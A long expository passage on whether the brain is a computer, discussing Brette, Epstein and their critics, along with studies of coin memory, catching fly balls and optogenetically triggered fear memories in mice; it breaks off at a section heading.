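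A model neuron like McCulloch and Pitts's shows what he means. Suppose it fires when its weighted inputs add up to at least 1. With two inputs weighted 1 each, it computes "A or B", and with weights of 0.5 each, it computes "A and B". It can compute either function only because a modeller can change the weights.

This objection does not defeat every version of the argument from neural networks. Richards and Lillicrap also cite a result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, which includes a single network with fixed connections that can run any program given to it as input. Unlike the pile, that network does not have to be rebuilt for each new function. But it relies on numbers of unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that a brain contains anything similar.

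Brette then asks who would program the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the areas of the cortex responsible for touch and movement, believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it. Few neuroscientists now accept this, and in his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) Brette considers whether evolution or the brain itself could be the programmer instead. He argues that evolution does not program the brain, because genes specify proteins and influence development without listing the strengths of synapses, and natural selection preserves random changes without having a goal. Nor does the brain program itself by learning, in his view, because learning changes synapses according to particular biological processes, which a cat cannot use to program itself to play chess.

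He also objects to treating synaptic weights as a program. In the simplest models, a list x records which neurons are active and a list w records the weights, and the next state is x(t+1) = f(x(t), w). The modeller sets w in advance, and running the model changes only x. In a brain the weights also change, so a model of it needs a second rule, w(t+1) = g(x(t), w(t)). Both lists are then variables of the system, and a user has no settings to choose.

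That is right about brains, but it does not fully distinguish them from laptops. A laptop stores its programs in the same memory as its data, and its own circuits can rewrite them. Described purely physically, the program is part of the machine's changing state. A laptop does differ in that a user can load almost any program from outside, but people can take in instructions too, as when someone reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then follows them.

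Brette granted something like this in 2022, when he wrote that an educated person might "literally and trivially" be a computer, though a brain, a cat or a young child would not be. In the 2026 book, he says that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer, because they are not programmable. The earlier position is easier to defend, and it is consistent with his main point that a person's ability to follow instructions does not show that the brain produces that ability, or any other, by following instructions.

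This is why the circularity of the metaphor matters to him. Engineers modelled computers on people doing sums, so anyone who calls the brain a computer is proposing that perceiving, deciding and moving all consist of tiny unconscious steps of the same kind. In Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), he adds that people need years of training to reason logically, so the mind is unlikely to be built from logical operations. That last argument is weak, because a system can be bad at something its parts do well. Early language models often got long multiplications wrong, although the chips running them multiplied numbers reliably billions of times a second.

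Reviewers have mostly taken Brette's book seriously. According to Wang's Chinese article *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?", 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that Brette argues powerfully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. Gomez-Marin, reviewing the book for Nature, praised it for challenging rigid frameworks that hold the field back. Wang cautions that the case is mostly theoretical, with little support from experiments or engineering. Neuroscientists are still divided. In December 2026, The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* presented a debate between two neuroscientists and a philosopher on whether to call brain activity computation at all.

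### Being computable and computing

A computer can calculate what a system will do even if the system itself calculates nothing. Brette's best example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe how a neuron produces a spike. The main equation gives the rate at which the voltage V across the membrane changes:

C × dV/dt = I − I_Na − I_K − I_L

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one unit. I is the current an experimenter injects, and the other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. The sodium and potassium currents depend on how many channels are open, which depends on the voltage. Further equations describe how the channels respond.

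A computer solves these equations in small steps. Suppose the voltage is −65 millivolts, the right-hand side comes to 10 microamps per square centimetre, and C is 1 microfarad per square centimetre. The voltage is rising at 10 millivolts per millisecond. A simple program might hold this rate constant for a hundredth of a millisecond, which moves the voltage to −64.9 millivolts. It then recalculates all the currents at the new voltage and takes another step. After a hundred steps it has covered one millisecond.

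Another programmer might use steps half as long, and a third might use a Runge–Kutta method, which estimates the rate of change at several points within each step and combines the results. All three programs can predict nearly the same spike using different sequences of operations. The neuron follows none of these sequences. Its voltage changes continuously as ions flow, and the steps exist only in the programs. Brette therefore calls the equations a model of the neuron, not an algorithm.

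In a post on his blog, *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette makes the same distinction with a sealed box of gas. Heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10%, so the new pressure is the correct result of a multiplication, even though the box went through no steps to calculate it. He also notes that pushing the first in a row of dominoes makes the rest fall in a sequence that could be described as an algorithm, whereas pushing a tent makes the poles, ropes and fabric all pull on one another at once. Until someone shows otherwise, he considers the brain more like the tent.

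Marcus could reply that transistors are like the tent. Their currents and voltages also change continuously, and a physicist would describe them with similar equations, but a chip made of them adds numbers by an algorithm. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations might describe the brain at the wrong level for finding its algorithms, just as the transistor equations would for the chip.

Brette replies that engineers had to work hard to give transistors that second level. A person calculating on paper relies on the figures staying the same until the person changes them. In a chip, a circuit called a flip-flop holds values in this way. It connects transistors so that they settle into one of two stable states, and other circuits read the result only after it has settled. Neurons influence one another all the time, without first settling into a stable state. Brette therefore argues that no one may assume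 brains have such a level, though he does not say that they never have stable states. He also accepts that a continuously changing system can carry out computations, especially if it can write things down. People doing mental arithmetic do seem to go through discrete steps, so the assumption is probably safe for some of what brains do, but it is much less safe for keeping one's balance.

### Watt's governor

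Brette uses an example from the philosopher Tim van Gelder to show that a system can control something without an algorithm. Steam engines in factories had to turn at a steady speed even as workers connected and disconnected machines. A device could do this with an algorithm, by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the steam valve and moving it. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor instead used a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

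At a constant speed the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where cos θ = g/(lω²). Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 59 degrees when it makes 76. But the angle also affects the speed, through the valve, so each continuously changes the other, and the governor never takes a measurement and then acts on it.

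Van Gelder concluded that the governor neither computes nor represents anything, and suggested that minds might work in a similar way. His argument is stronger about algorithms than about representation. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, since it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it. The angle can also misrepresent the speed, for example if a rusty hinge holds the arms too low. A brain could likewise contain representations without running algorithms, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

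### Whether a rock computes everything

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that loose definitions of a computer have a much bigger problem than thrown balls. His argument used finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. One simple automaton alternates between state A and state B. A rock's exact physical condition is always changing slightly, so its conditions during four successive minutes can be named s1, s2, s3 and s4. If "A" means "s1 or s3" and "B" means "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B over those four minutes, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any finite automaton, given suitable labels.

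John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that such arguments imply that a rock and a human being have the same functional organisation. The rock would then have a mind if the right computations were enough to produce one.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replies that Putnam's argument fails because it ignores what the system would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 85 for 47 + 38 would have shown 86 if someone had typed 47 + 39. The rock's labels describe only what happened to it, and someone chose them afterwards. Chalmers also favours automata whose states have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, as the digits of a number correspond to separate circuits in a chip. For any given complicated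 program, very few objects meet these conditions.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop defends a weaker claim in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). He argues that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This could matter to someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what a system actually does. It makes no difference to what the system can do, because a rock whose states are labelled to match one game by a chess program cannot respond to a different opening.

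Brette thinks a definition of computing is flawed if philosophers have to struggle to exclude rocks. On the loosest definitions, he says, Turing and von Neumann could have had a computer just by looking at a rock in the right way, but building one was very hard.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computing in a way that excludes rocks without requiring a programmer. According to a British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of his book *Physical Computation* (2018), he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process "vehicles", which are physical states such as voltages or marks on paper, according to rules. A thrown ball follows laws, but its function is not to process vehicles. Digital vehicles come in kinds that the mechanism can tell apart unambiguously, while analog vehicles vary continuously, and a mechanism can measure them only within a margin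 of error. Piccinini also argues in the book that computing does not require representation, whereas Brette cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the opposite view.

On Piccinini's account, the brain could compute without being a computer, just as a simple calculator computes without being programmable. The brain would not need a user, because natural selection can give an organ a function, as it gave the heart the function of pumping. It would not need discrete steps either, because analog computation counts. Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar have argued that the brain's computations are neither digital nor analog, since spikes are discrete events but their rate and timing vary continuously.

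The definition may still be too broad. In a comment on Piccinini's post *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), Eric Thomson asked whether the definition would include simple enzymes, or organisms that merely move towards light. Piccinini called this a great point. If an enzyme computes, a neuroscientist learns very little about how a brain works from the fact that it computes.

### Computation as a simplification

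The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system. In *Why the brain is not a computer*, Cooperrider (2026) interviews her about her view that comparing the brain to a computer is one way scientists simplify things they could not otherwise study. Someone who models a synapse as a single number ignores most of its chemistry. If the model predicts well, the omission was harmless for prediction, but the model's success does not show that the synapse is only a number.

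Her article "Artifacts and levels of abstraction", which Matassi, Martinez and Mishra (2023) include in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, applies this to Marr's levels. Engineers design computers so that a programmer can ignore the transistors, which is why the levels are so easy to separate. No one designed the brain this way, so its algorithm, if it has one, may depend on details of the tissue.

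Other sciences also simplify, and physicists keep using equations that ignore friction. Chirimuuta's view is therefore compatible with continuing to use computational models. But it undermines the inference that, because a model is useful, a copy of the brain containing only what the model contains would have everything that matters.

### Which of these disputes affect what machines can do

Engineers replaced many centrifugal governors with electronic ones that measure the speed and calculate a correction. The centrifugal governor had no algorithm to extract, but engineers could still write one that did the same job. Most disputes about whether the brain is "really" a computer are likewise irrelevant to what a program can achieve. Wang reports that a group of DeepMind researchers made a similar point when they replied to Brette's 2019 criticism of neural codes that their Go-playing program,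 AlphaGo, had succeeded without relying on any idea about how neurons encode information.

The common reply that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm does not make anybody wet, doesn't matter for many abilities. A chess move from a simulation is a real chess move, and signals from a simulation can drive a real robot's motors. But the program has to run fast enough. Brette observes that a digital clock needs something that ticks regularly as well as a counter, because counting alone would not give the time. Likewise, an emulation that took an hour to compute one second of brain activity could not ride a bicycle, however accurate it was.

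In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too closely tied to the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But a program can record the concentration of a chemical in binary digits, to whatever precision the programmer chooses, and calculate how it changes. This kind of complexity means that a simulation needs more computing power, not that it is impossible. Olkowski's larger claim is about consciousness, and a machine could perform a task whether or not it was conscious.

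Some of the disputes have practical consequences. If Chirimuuta is right that the details of brain tissue may matter, Sandberg and Bostrom's premise of scale separation is less secure. And if most of what the brain does has no discrete steps, researchers could still discover the laws it follows and simulate them on a computer, but they might never find a short algorithm that does the same work with less computation.

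Richards and Lillicrap say that nobody has convincingly shown that brains can solve problems that no algorithm can, and Brette's argument does not require that they can. Brette is sceptical that engineers could ever build a machine that is alive or conscious, but describes himself as agnostic about whether it is possible in principle. He objects that current AI gets its goals from programmers, whereas living things have their own goals because they must keep finding energy to stay alive. Even if that is true, a machine may do very well at a goal someone else has given it.

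## Behavioural studies: remembering a banknote and catching a ball

Epstein published his essay in the online magazine Aeon on 18 May 2016. He spends little of it on definitions and mostly discusses what people do, such as drawing a banknote from memory or running to catch a ball. He thinks these examples count against the idea that brains store and process information. Psychologists have studied very similar tasks in controlled experiments, and the results support only part of what he says.

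### The case in Aeon and Krakauer's reply

Epstein writes that a healthy newborn starts life with senses, reflexes and powerful ways of learning. He lists eighteen things that people never have, including algorithms, representations, data, rules, knowledge, memories and symbols. He says people change by, for example, watching what others do or receiving rewards and punishments. Someone who has learned a song can sing it, but in his view the brain does not contain the song.

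Epstein thinks the opposing view comes from a faulty syllogism: all computers can behave intelligently, all computers are information processors, and therefore everything that can behave intelligently is an information processor. This is a bad argument, because all trout can swim and have gills, but it doesn't follow that everything that can swim has gills. However, Epstein quotes nobody who argues this way. Richards and Lillicrap, for instance, argue from what people can do with pencil and paper.

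Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) reports a reply by David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer blames arguments like Epstein's on "M3 mayhem", his name for confusing mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information is a measurable reduction in uncertainty. If a ball is equally likely to land in any of four parts of a field, a glance that shows which one supplies two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Krakauer says that brains constantly reduce uncertainty in this sense when they turn light and vibrations in the air into sights and sounds. He adds that the theory is not a metaphor, because it has helped engineers build cochlear implants and robotic limbs that people control with their brains.

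If "information" has Shannon's meaning, Krakauer is right that brains process it, contrary to Epstein's claim. But Epstein was thinking of something closer to the bytes in a file, and Shannon's theory does not imply that brains contain anything like those. The arms of Watt's governor also carry information, in Shannon's sense, about the engine's speed. Krakauer's reply therefore does not settle Epstein's claims about algorithms and stored memories, which Epstein supports with his examples.

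### Drawing money from memory

Epstein has often asked a student in class to draw a dollar bill on the board from memory, in as much detail as possible. He then covers the drawing, tapes up a real bill and asks the student to draw it again. For the essay he asked an intern, Jinny Hyun, to do the same. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but her drawing from memory was very poor compared with the one she made with the bill in view. Epstein concludes that her brain held no representation of the bill and that neuroscientists will not find one in a thousand years.

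The best-known controlled version is a 1979 study by Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams, who asked 20 people to draw both sides of a US penny. On average, they included and correctly placed only 39% of its features, such as the date and the inscriptions. Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993), in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, repeated the task with 16 students who had not studied another coin immediately beforehand, and the students scored only 28%.

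Marmie and colleagues also tested whether people could do better if they tried. All 32 students spent one minute studying a 1941 dime, a coin that most of them had probably never seen. Half drew it straight away and again a week later, and the other half drew it only a week later. Overall, the students included and correctly placed 69% of the dime's features, compared with 29% of the penny's. Those who drew the dime twice scored 84% the first time and 54% a week later, still far above any group's average for the penny. Some of them had looked at coins during the week, which may have helped a little but can't explain the 84%.

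One minute of attention therefore did more for people's memory of a penny than years of handling pennies. The usual explanation, which Macmillan's *An Example of Encoding Failure* gives to psychology students, is that most people never memorise a penny's details. The same is probably true of dollar bills. Poor drawings are weak evidence about what a brain can store if the people drawing had never tried to learn the design.

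Epstein anticipates this objection. He says that even if Hyun had memorised the bill and drawn it well, her brain would not have stored an image, and she would simply have become "better prepared to draw it accurately". But a bad drawing is evidence against storage only if a good one would have been evidence for it, so on his account the exercise does not test whether the brain stores images.

The kinds of mistakes people make are more informative than how many they make. In *A schema for common cents*, Rubin and Kontis (1983) asked 125 students to draw a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter. They then combined the most popular choices into a typical front for each coin. Apart from the portrait and the number, all four fronts were the same, and none matched a real coin. They gave the coin's value, which no real front did, and left out "Liberty", which was on every real front. More students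 drew Lincoln facing left than right on the penny, although he faces right. When another 75 students designed an imaginary coin worth 2, 7 or 20 cents, their most popular choices produced the same layout.

Rubin and Kontis infer that people remember a general plan for coins, called a schema, and fill in details that seem reasonable. They warn that they found the plan by combining many drawings, so perhaps no single student had all of it in mind. The students rarely wrote anything that does not appear on some coin, so they were not guessing at random. They hardly needed the details, because size, colour and the feel of the edge are enough to tell US coins apart.

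People also recognise far more than they can draw. In 1965 Nickerson found exceptionally good memory for pictures when people only had to say whether they had seen each one before. But recognition also has limits. PsyPost's *85 college students tried to draw the Apple logo from memory* (2015) describes an experiment in which one of the 85 students drew the logo correctly and fewer than half could pick it out from similar ones.

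These results rule out the idea that the brain stores a complete picture of everything a person sees, but they do not rule out partial storage. Epstein says that Hyun's first drawing would probably have looked nothing like the second if she had never seen a dollar bill. Something that depended on the bill's appearance must therefore have lasted in her brain until she drew it. Epstein calls this an orderly change, though most psychologists would call it a memory. A program could also produce the students' errors if it stored one layout for all coins, a few facts about each, and a rule for filling the gaps. Joho the Blog's *The brain is not a computer and the world is not information* remarks that someone who thinks the brain is a computer could conclude from Epstein's exercise that it is not a very good computer.

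### Retelling a story

Epstein also cites *Remembering* (1932), by the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, as evidence that the brain never makes a copy of a story. Bartlett gave students a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and asked them to reproduce it repeatedly after various intervals. According to a Chinese review by Liu, there were 20 students, and Bartlett chose the tale partly because it came from a very different culture and its events had no obvious logical order. The students left more out as time passed, made the story more logical, and added new material.

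For decades nobody replicated this result, as Bergman and Roediger report in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* One reason seems to have been the timing of the tests. People often remember more on each attempt when tests are close together, whereas long gaps give them time to forget. Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure more closely and tested people after 15 minutes, a week and, where they could, six months. They found that people remembered less of the story over time and distorted more of what they remembered.

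Bartlett's findings are therefore probably sound, but they do not show that memory is always inaccurate. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that he also described impressively detailed and accurate recall, which he tried to explain with the same theory of schemas. The method used to test recall also affects its accuracy. In *Bartlett revisited*, the number of words correctly recalled from a list stayed the same when one person recalled it repeatedly, but fell sharply when each person passed the list on to the next.

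Bartlett's work is evidence against the idea that the brain replays recordings, and Epstein is right that many people imagine memory this way. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the brain stores part of an experience and reconstructs the rest, because a person who rebuilds a story from its gist must have kept the gist. To decide whether specific physical changes hold specific memories, researchers have to look inside brains.

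### Whether a copy of a brain would mean anything

Epstein draws a further conclusion from Bartlett, which he calls the "uniqueness problem". If two people hear Beethoven's Fifth Symphony at the same concert, he argues, the changes in their brains will almost certainly be completely different, because each change builds on a brain already shaped by a lifetime of other experiences. For this reason, he objects that a snapshot of a brain would mean nothing outside its own body. Citing the neurobiologist Steven Rose, he adds that the snapshot might also be meaningless without the owner's whole life history. A scientist might also need to know the states of more than a thousand proteins at every connection, and how the brain's moment-to-moment activity keeps the whole system working.

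"Completely different" seems too strong. The students in Rubin and Kontis's study had led different lives, but they made similar mistakes when they drew coins. Their brains may still have produced those drawings through quite different connections. That would be a real obstacle to reading memories from a scan, because a researcher who had worked out how one brain holds a tune could not assume that the next brain holds it in the same way.

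But a copying forecast does not require anyone to read the memories. If two cooks write the same recipe in private shorthands, neither can read the other's notes, but a photocopier works equally well on both. The point about life history fails for a similar reason. A person's past can affect what they do next only through changes still present in the brain, the body or the surroundings. Somebody interpreting a scan might well need the history, but a program that ran the scan forward would need only those changes and the laws that govern them.

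The uniqueness problem still means that a brain scan would have to be detailed. If everyone's synapses differ in ways that matter, engineers cannot fill gaps in a scan with typical values from other brains, and if the thousand proteins matter too, the scan has to include them. This makes copying a brain harder, possibly much harder, but a copy that included these details would not be meaningless.

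### Two rules for catching a ball

Epstein's favourite example is a baseball player running to catch a fly ball. In one explanation, the player estimates how hard and at what angle the batter hit the ball, builds an internal model of its path, and uses that model to guide every movement. In the other, the player just keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship to the surroundings. Epstein says this second method is "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms".

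The physicist Seville Chapman published the simplest rule of the second kind in 1968. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at eye height and, without air resistance, travels at 20 metres per second across the field with an initial upward speed that is also 20 metres per second. It returns to eye height after about 4.1 seconds, some 82 metres away. Let T be the flight time, g the acceleration due to gravity and v the horizontal speed. After t seconds the ball's height above eye level is gt(T − t)/2, and its horizontal distance from a fielder waiting at the landing point is v(T − t). The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance. T − t cancels, leaving gt/(2v), so the tangent grows at a steady rate.

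For a fielder standing in the wrong place, it does not:

| Fielder's position | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Ten metres too deep | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ten metres too close | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

If the fielder is too deep, the tangent rises more and more slowly, which is a cue to run in. If the fielder is too close, it rises faster and faster, which is a cue to run back. A fielder who keeps the rise steady will meet the ball without knowing its speed, its distance or the strength of gravity. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation.

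Epstein cites a different rule, which Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed in Science in 1995. The fielder runs so that the ball's image traces a straight line against the background, which means keeping its upward and sideways movements in proportion. If the image has moved one unit sideways by the time it has risen two, it should have moved two sideways by the time it has risen four. This rule constrains the direction in which the image moves, whereas Chapman's constrains how fast it climbs. McBeath's rule doesn't help when the ball comes straight at the fielder, because the image then moves in a vertical line wherever the fielder stands.

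### Which rule fielders follow

The two rules and the prediction theory all lead to similar running paths when a ball flies normally. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore used virtual reality to make balls fly in physically impossible ways. In their experiment, which Brown University (2010) describes, eight varsity baseball and four varsity softball players wore headsets and chased virtual fly balls in a room 40 feet square. The researchers recorded the positions of the players' heads and gloves, and found that the players moved as Chapman's rule predicts. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads" to work out where the ball will land.

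McBeath's later work also supports Chapman's rule for some catches. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) call it the only mechanism with experimental support for balls hit directly towards a fielder. They use it to explain why professionals sometimes stagger about under very high balls. Such a ball leaves the bat with a lot of backspin, which produces a force at right angles to its motion. This force slows the ball's progress across the field on the way up and speeds it up on the way down, so the path can have a sharp point or even a loop at the top. When McBeath and colleagues applied Chapman's rule to these paths, the simulated fielder ran back and forth much as real ones do. Former major league infielders said this matched their experience.

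So by the time Epstein wrote, the rule he chose was not the one with the best support. This hardly affects his argument, since a fielder can follow either rule without predicting anything. A bigger problem for him is that people do some things that Chapman's rule cannot explain. The rule works only while the fielder watches the ball, but in the 1954 World Series Willie Mays turned his back on a fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Fielders can also often tell that a ball is out of reach. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that fielders do not use optical acceleration to judge this.

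The strongest recent evidence for prediction comes from *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), which proposes that people combine what they see with their knowledge of gravity and the ball's size. A football 22 centimetres wide that looks 0.0055 radians wide must be 40 metres away. If it starts to rise in the fielder's view at 0.43 radians per second, its upward speed is about 17 metres per second, and gravity will bring it back to eye level in about 3.5 seconds. Similar formulas predict where it will land, and the fielder keeps updating the predictions while running.

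Aguado and López-Moliner tested this by making gravity in virtual reality normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. They analysed data from 11 people, who each ran after 900 virtual footballs that landed 3 metres from where the person started. A runner who partly expects normal gravity will overestimate how long a ball stays up when gravity is stronger. The runners' paths changed in the way this theory predicted. A model that used only visual rules could not reproduce the pattern, even with extra adjustable settings.

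They explain that this does not contradict Fink's results, because under normal gravity their model and the visual rules predict almost the same movements. The task may have encouraged people to predict, because the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and the runners had to press a button when they thought it was back at eye height. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can use expectations about gravity while they run, which Epstein's account leaves out.

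### Why a simple rule can look like prediction

Boris Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) instead asked what an ideal catcher would do. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, they simulate a catcher who cannot see perfectly and reacts after a delay. At every moment, the catcher estimates where everything is and how uncertain that estimate is. The program looks for the sequence of movements that best combines ending up near the ball, staying well informed about it and saving energy. After the catcher makes the first movement and looks again, the program makes a new plan.

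In one simulation the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land, as in an earlier experiment with people. The catcher's movements satisfied both Chapman's and McBeath's rules about as closely as people's movements do, although the researchers had not programmed either rule into it. When they sent the ball over the catcher's head, so that running backwards would be too slow, the catcher turned away, sprinted and looked round again later, and its movements no longer satisfied any of the rules. The catcher generally relied on prediction when its reactions were slow compared with the ball's flight and its predictions were reliable, and looked at the ball more often when its predictions were poor.

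*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) reaches a related result mathematically. The best way to pursue a target shifts from prediction towards simple chasing when distance from the target is penalised during the pursuit as well as at the end.

Belousov and colleagues describe their account as an explanation at the computational level, Marr's term for the problem a system solves. They do not show that human brains perform these calculations. But their simulation undermines an inference Epstein relies on. A fielder's path can fit a simple visual rule perfectly even if the fielder has been predicting all along, so the path alone cannot rule out prediction.

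### Whether the rule is an algorithm

Epstein takes his general position from a small group of psychologists and philosophers who reject representations, including Anthony Chemero of the University of Cincinnati, who wrote *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). Chemero explains intelligent behaviour as a direct interaction between organisms and their surroundings, and denies that people have to build an inner picture of the world and calculate with it. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, by Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka, applies the same approach to the fielder. They say the fielder only has to move in a particular way relative to the ball's current motion. On their view, the changing scene contains the information the fielder needs, and running makes it available.

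An obvious reply is that Chapman's rule is itself a short procedure. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* states it as three conditions: the ball will reach the fielder if its optical acceleration is zero, fly over if it is positive, and land in front if it is negative. A programmer can turn these into instructions to stay, run back or run in, repeated many times a second. McBeath and colleagues cite working mobile robots and dogs catching Frisbees as further support for the rule. Engineers have also built robots that catch balls in a way that Epstein says people do not. According to *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023), some choose the catching point and plan the whole movement by solving an optimisation problem.

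Chemero could rightly answer that a program for a robot proves nothing about a person, just as an electronic governor does not show that Watt's governor followed instructions. The fielder's eyes and legs might be coupled continuously, like the governor's arms and valve. The behavioural evidence fits both this possibility and a brain that runs the rule in steps, so it does not justify Epstein in saying that catching is free of algorithms, or his critics in saying that it requires one.

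His argument about representation is weaker. To follow Chapman's rule, a fielder needs some internal state that varies with the ball's optical acceleration and affects the legs. Under a high pop-up, that state can send the fielder forwards when the ball is going to land behind. The state therefore seems to represent where the ball is heading, sometimes wrongly. Chemero's side could reply that the state is never wrong about the image in the eye, and that the rule fails for such balls. That reply is consistent, but both sides then accept that the state depends on the ball and guides the running, and they disagree only about whether to call it a representation.

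### What the fielder implies for the extraction assumption

Something like extraction has already succeeded for a very small piece of human skill. Chapman used the geometry of a ball's flight, without examining a brain, to find a rule that gets a fielder to the ball. Engineers can run this rule on a robot, and it works whether or not human brains use it. Anti-representational psychology is therefore no obstacle to building machines that match this skill. If anything, it helps, since a robot that needs only one visual quantity is easier to build than one that has to model the whole flight.

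The rule does depend on a moving body and a visible ball, because fielders run in response to what they see, and what they see depends on how they run. A program that contained only the brain's part would have nothing to respond to, so engineers would have to connect it to a robot or to a simulated body and surroundings. To that extent, Epstein is right that a brain's state means nothing outside its body, although any sufficiently similar body might work.

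The fielder is a less encouraging example for anyone who expects to discover the brain's own algorithms. Several procedures can produce nearly the same running path, and researchers can tell them apart only under unusual conditions such as altered gravity. Chapman published his rule in 1968, and in 2025 Aguado and López-Moliner were still arguing about whether fielders predict where the ball will land. Catching a ball takes a few seconds, involves simple physics and is easy to film. Behaviour alone will give researchers much less evidence about the procedures behind planning or conversation.

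## Recordings and manipulations of neurons: stored memories and neural codes

After his intern drew a dollar bill poorly from memory, Epstein predicted that neuroscientists would not find a stored image of one in the brain even in a thousand years. Nobody has looked for such an image, but since 2012 neuroscientists have found cells in mice that can bring back a particular memory when activated with light. Others have worked out how a small circuit in the fly brain adds directions together. Both kinds of experiment study neurons directly, so they can test claims about storage and processing that cannot be tested with drawings or running paths.

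### Switching on a fear memory with light

In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice in which they could label and control neurons in the dentate gyrus. This region is part of the hippocampus, which mammals need to remember places and events. Cells there made a light-sensitive channel if they were active while the mouse's food was free of the drug doxycycline, so the researchers chose which experience to label by changing the food. Later, blue light from an optical fibre opened the channels and made the labelled cells fire.

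The mice first spent five days getting used to chamber A, where the light went on and off and they showed almost no freezing, a sign of fear. The researchers then took them off the drug and gave them foot shocks in a different chamber, B. Once back on the drug and in chamber A, where they had never been shocked, the 12 mice in the main group froze about 15% of the time when the light was on and significantly less when it was off.

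Another 12 mice visited chamber B without getting shocks. They had as many labelled cells as the shocked mice, but the light did not make them freeze. The light also had no effect on 12 mice that got the shocks but whose labelled cells lacked the channel. For five more mice, the researchers labelled the cells that were active in a third, harmless chamber and then gave the shocks in B without labelling anything. These mice also had a fear memory, but shining light on the cells labelled in the harmless chamber did not trigger it.

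Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to a place where they have had shocks, so 15% is low. Liu and colleagues suspected that they had also labelled irrelevant cells during the two days off the drug. When they shortened this period to one day, freezing rose to about 25%. When they instead put fibres on both sides of the brain, freezing rose to about 35%. They had not shown that a mouse needs these cells to remember, but *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists a later experiment in which silencing such cells weakened recall.

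### Creating a false memory

In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Liu and others used the same method to make mice fear a place where nothing had hurt them (their paper is reprinted with explanatory notes in Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories*). They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a safe chamber, A. The next day they shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to activate the cells for A. The eight mice then froze much more in A than they had before, but not in an unfamiliar chamber. Six mice whose cells lacked the light-sensitive channel showed no such fear of A.

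This experiment answers a common objection to the first one. *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* (2020) argues that it is hardly surprising if an animal repeats a behaviour when experimenters reactivate the neurons that were active during it. But the cells for chamber A were not linked to fear when Ramirez labelled them. After the pairing with shocks, light on those cells made mice freeze about 25% of the time in yet another chamber. The light had no such effect on mice that had received the same shocks without it. Learning had therefore changed the effect of activating those cells.

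As Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) explain in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, the researchers linked an existing memory of a place to a real shock rather than writing a memory from scratch. They could not have given a mouse the memory of a chamber it had never visited.

The method also failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The groups of cells activated by two different chambers overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so reactivating the cells for one chamber may not have brought back a memory specific to that chamber. The timing of the light also matters. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (2022) reports that CA1 cells respond better to four pulses a second than to the twenty that work in the dentate gyrus. As its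 title indicates, a single memory is spread across several regions, so the dentate gyrus holds only part of it.

### Why a trigger is not a readable file

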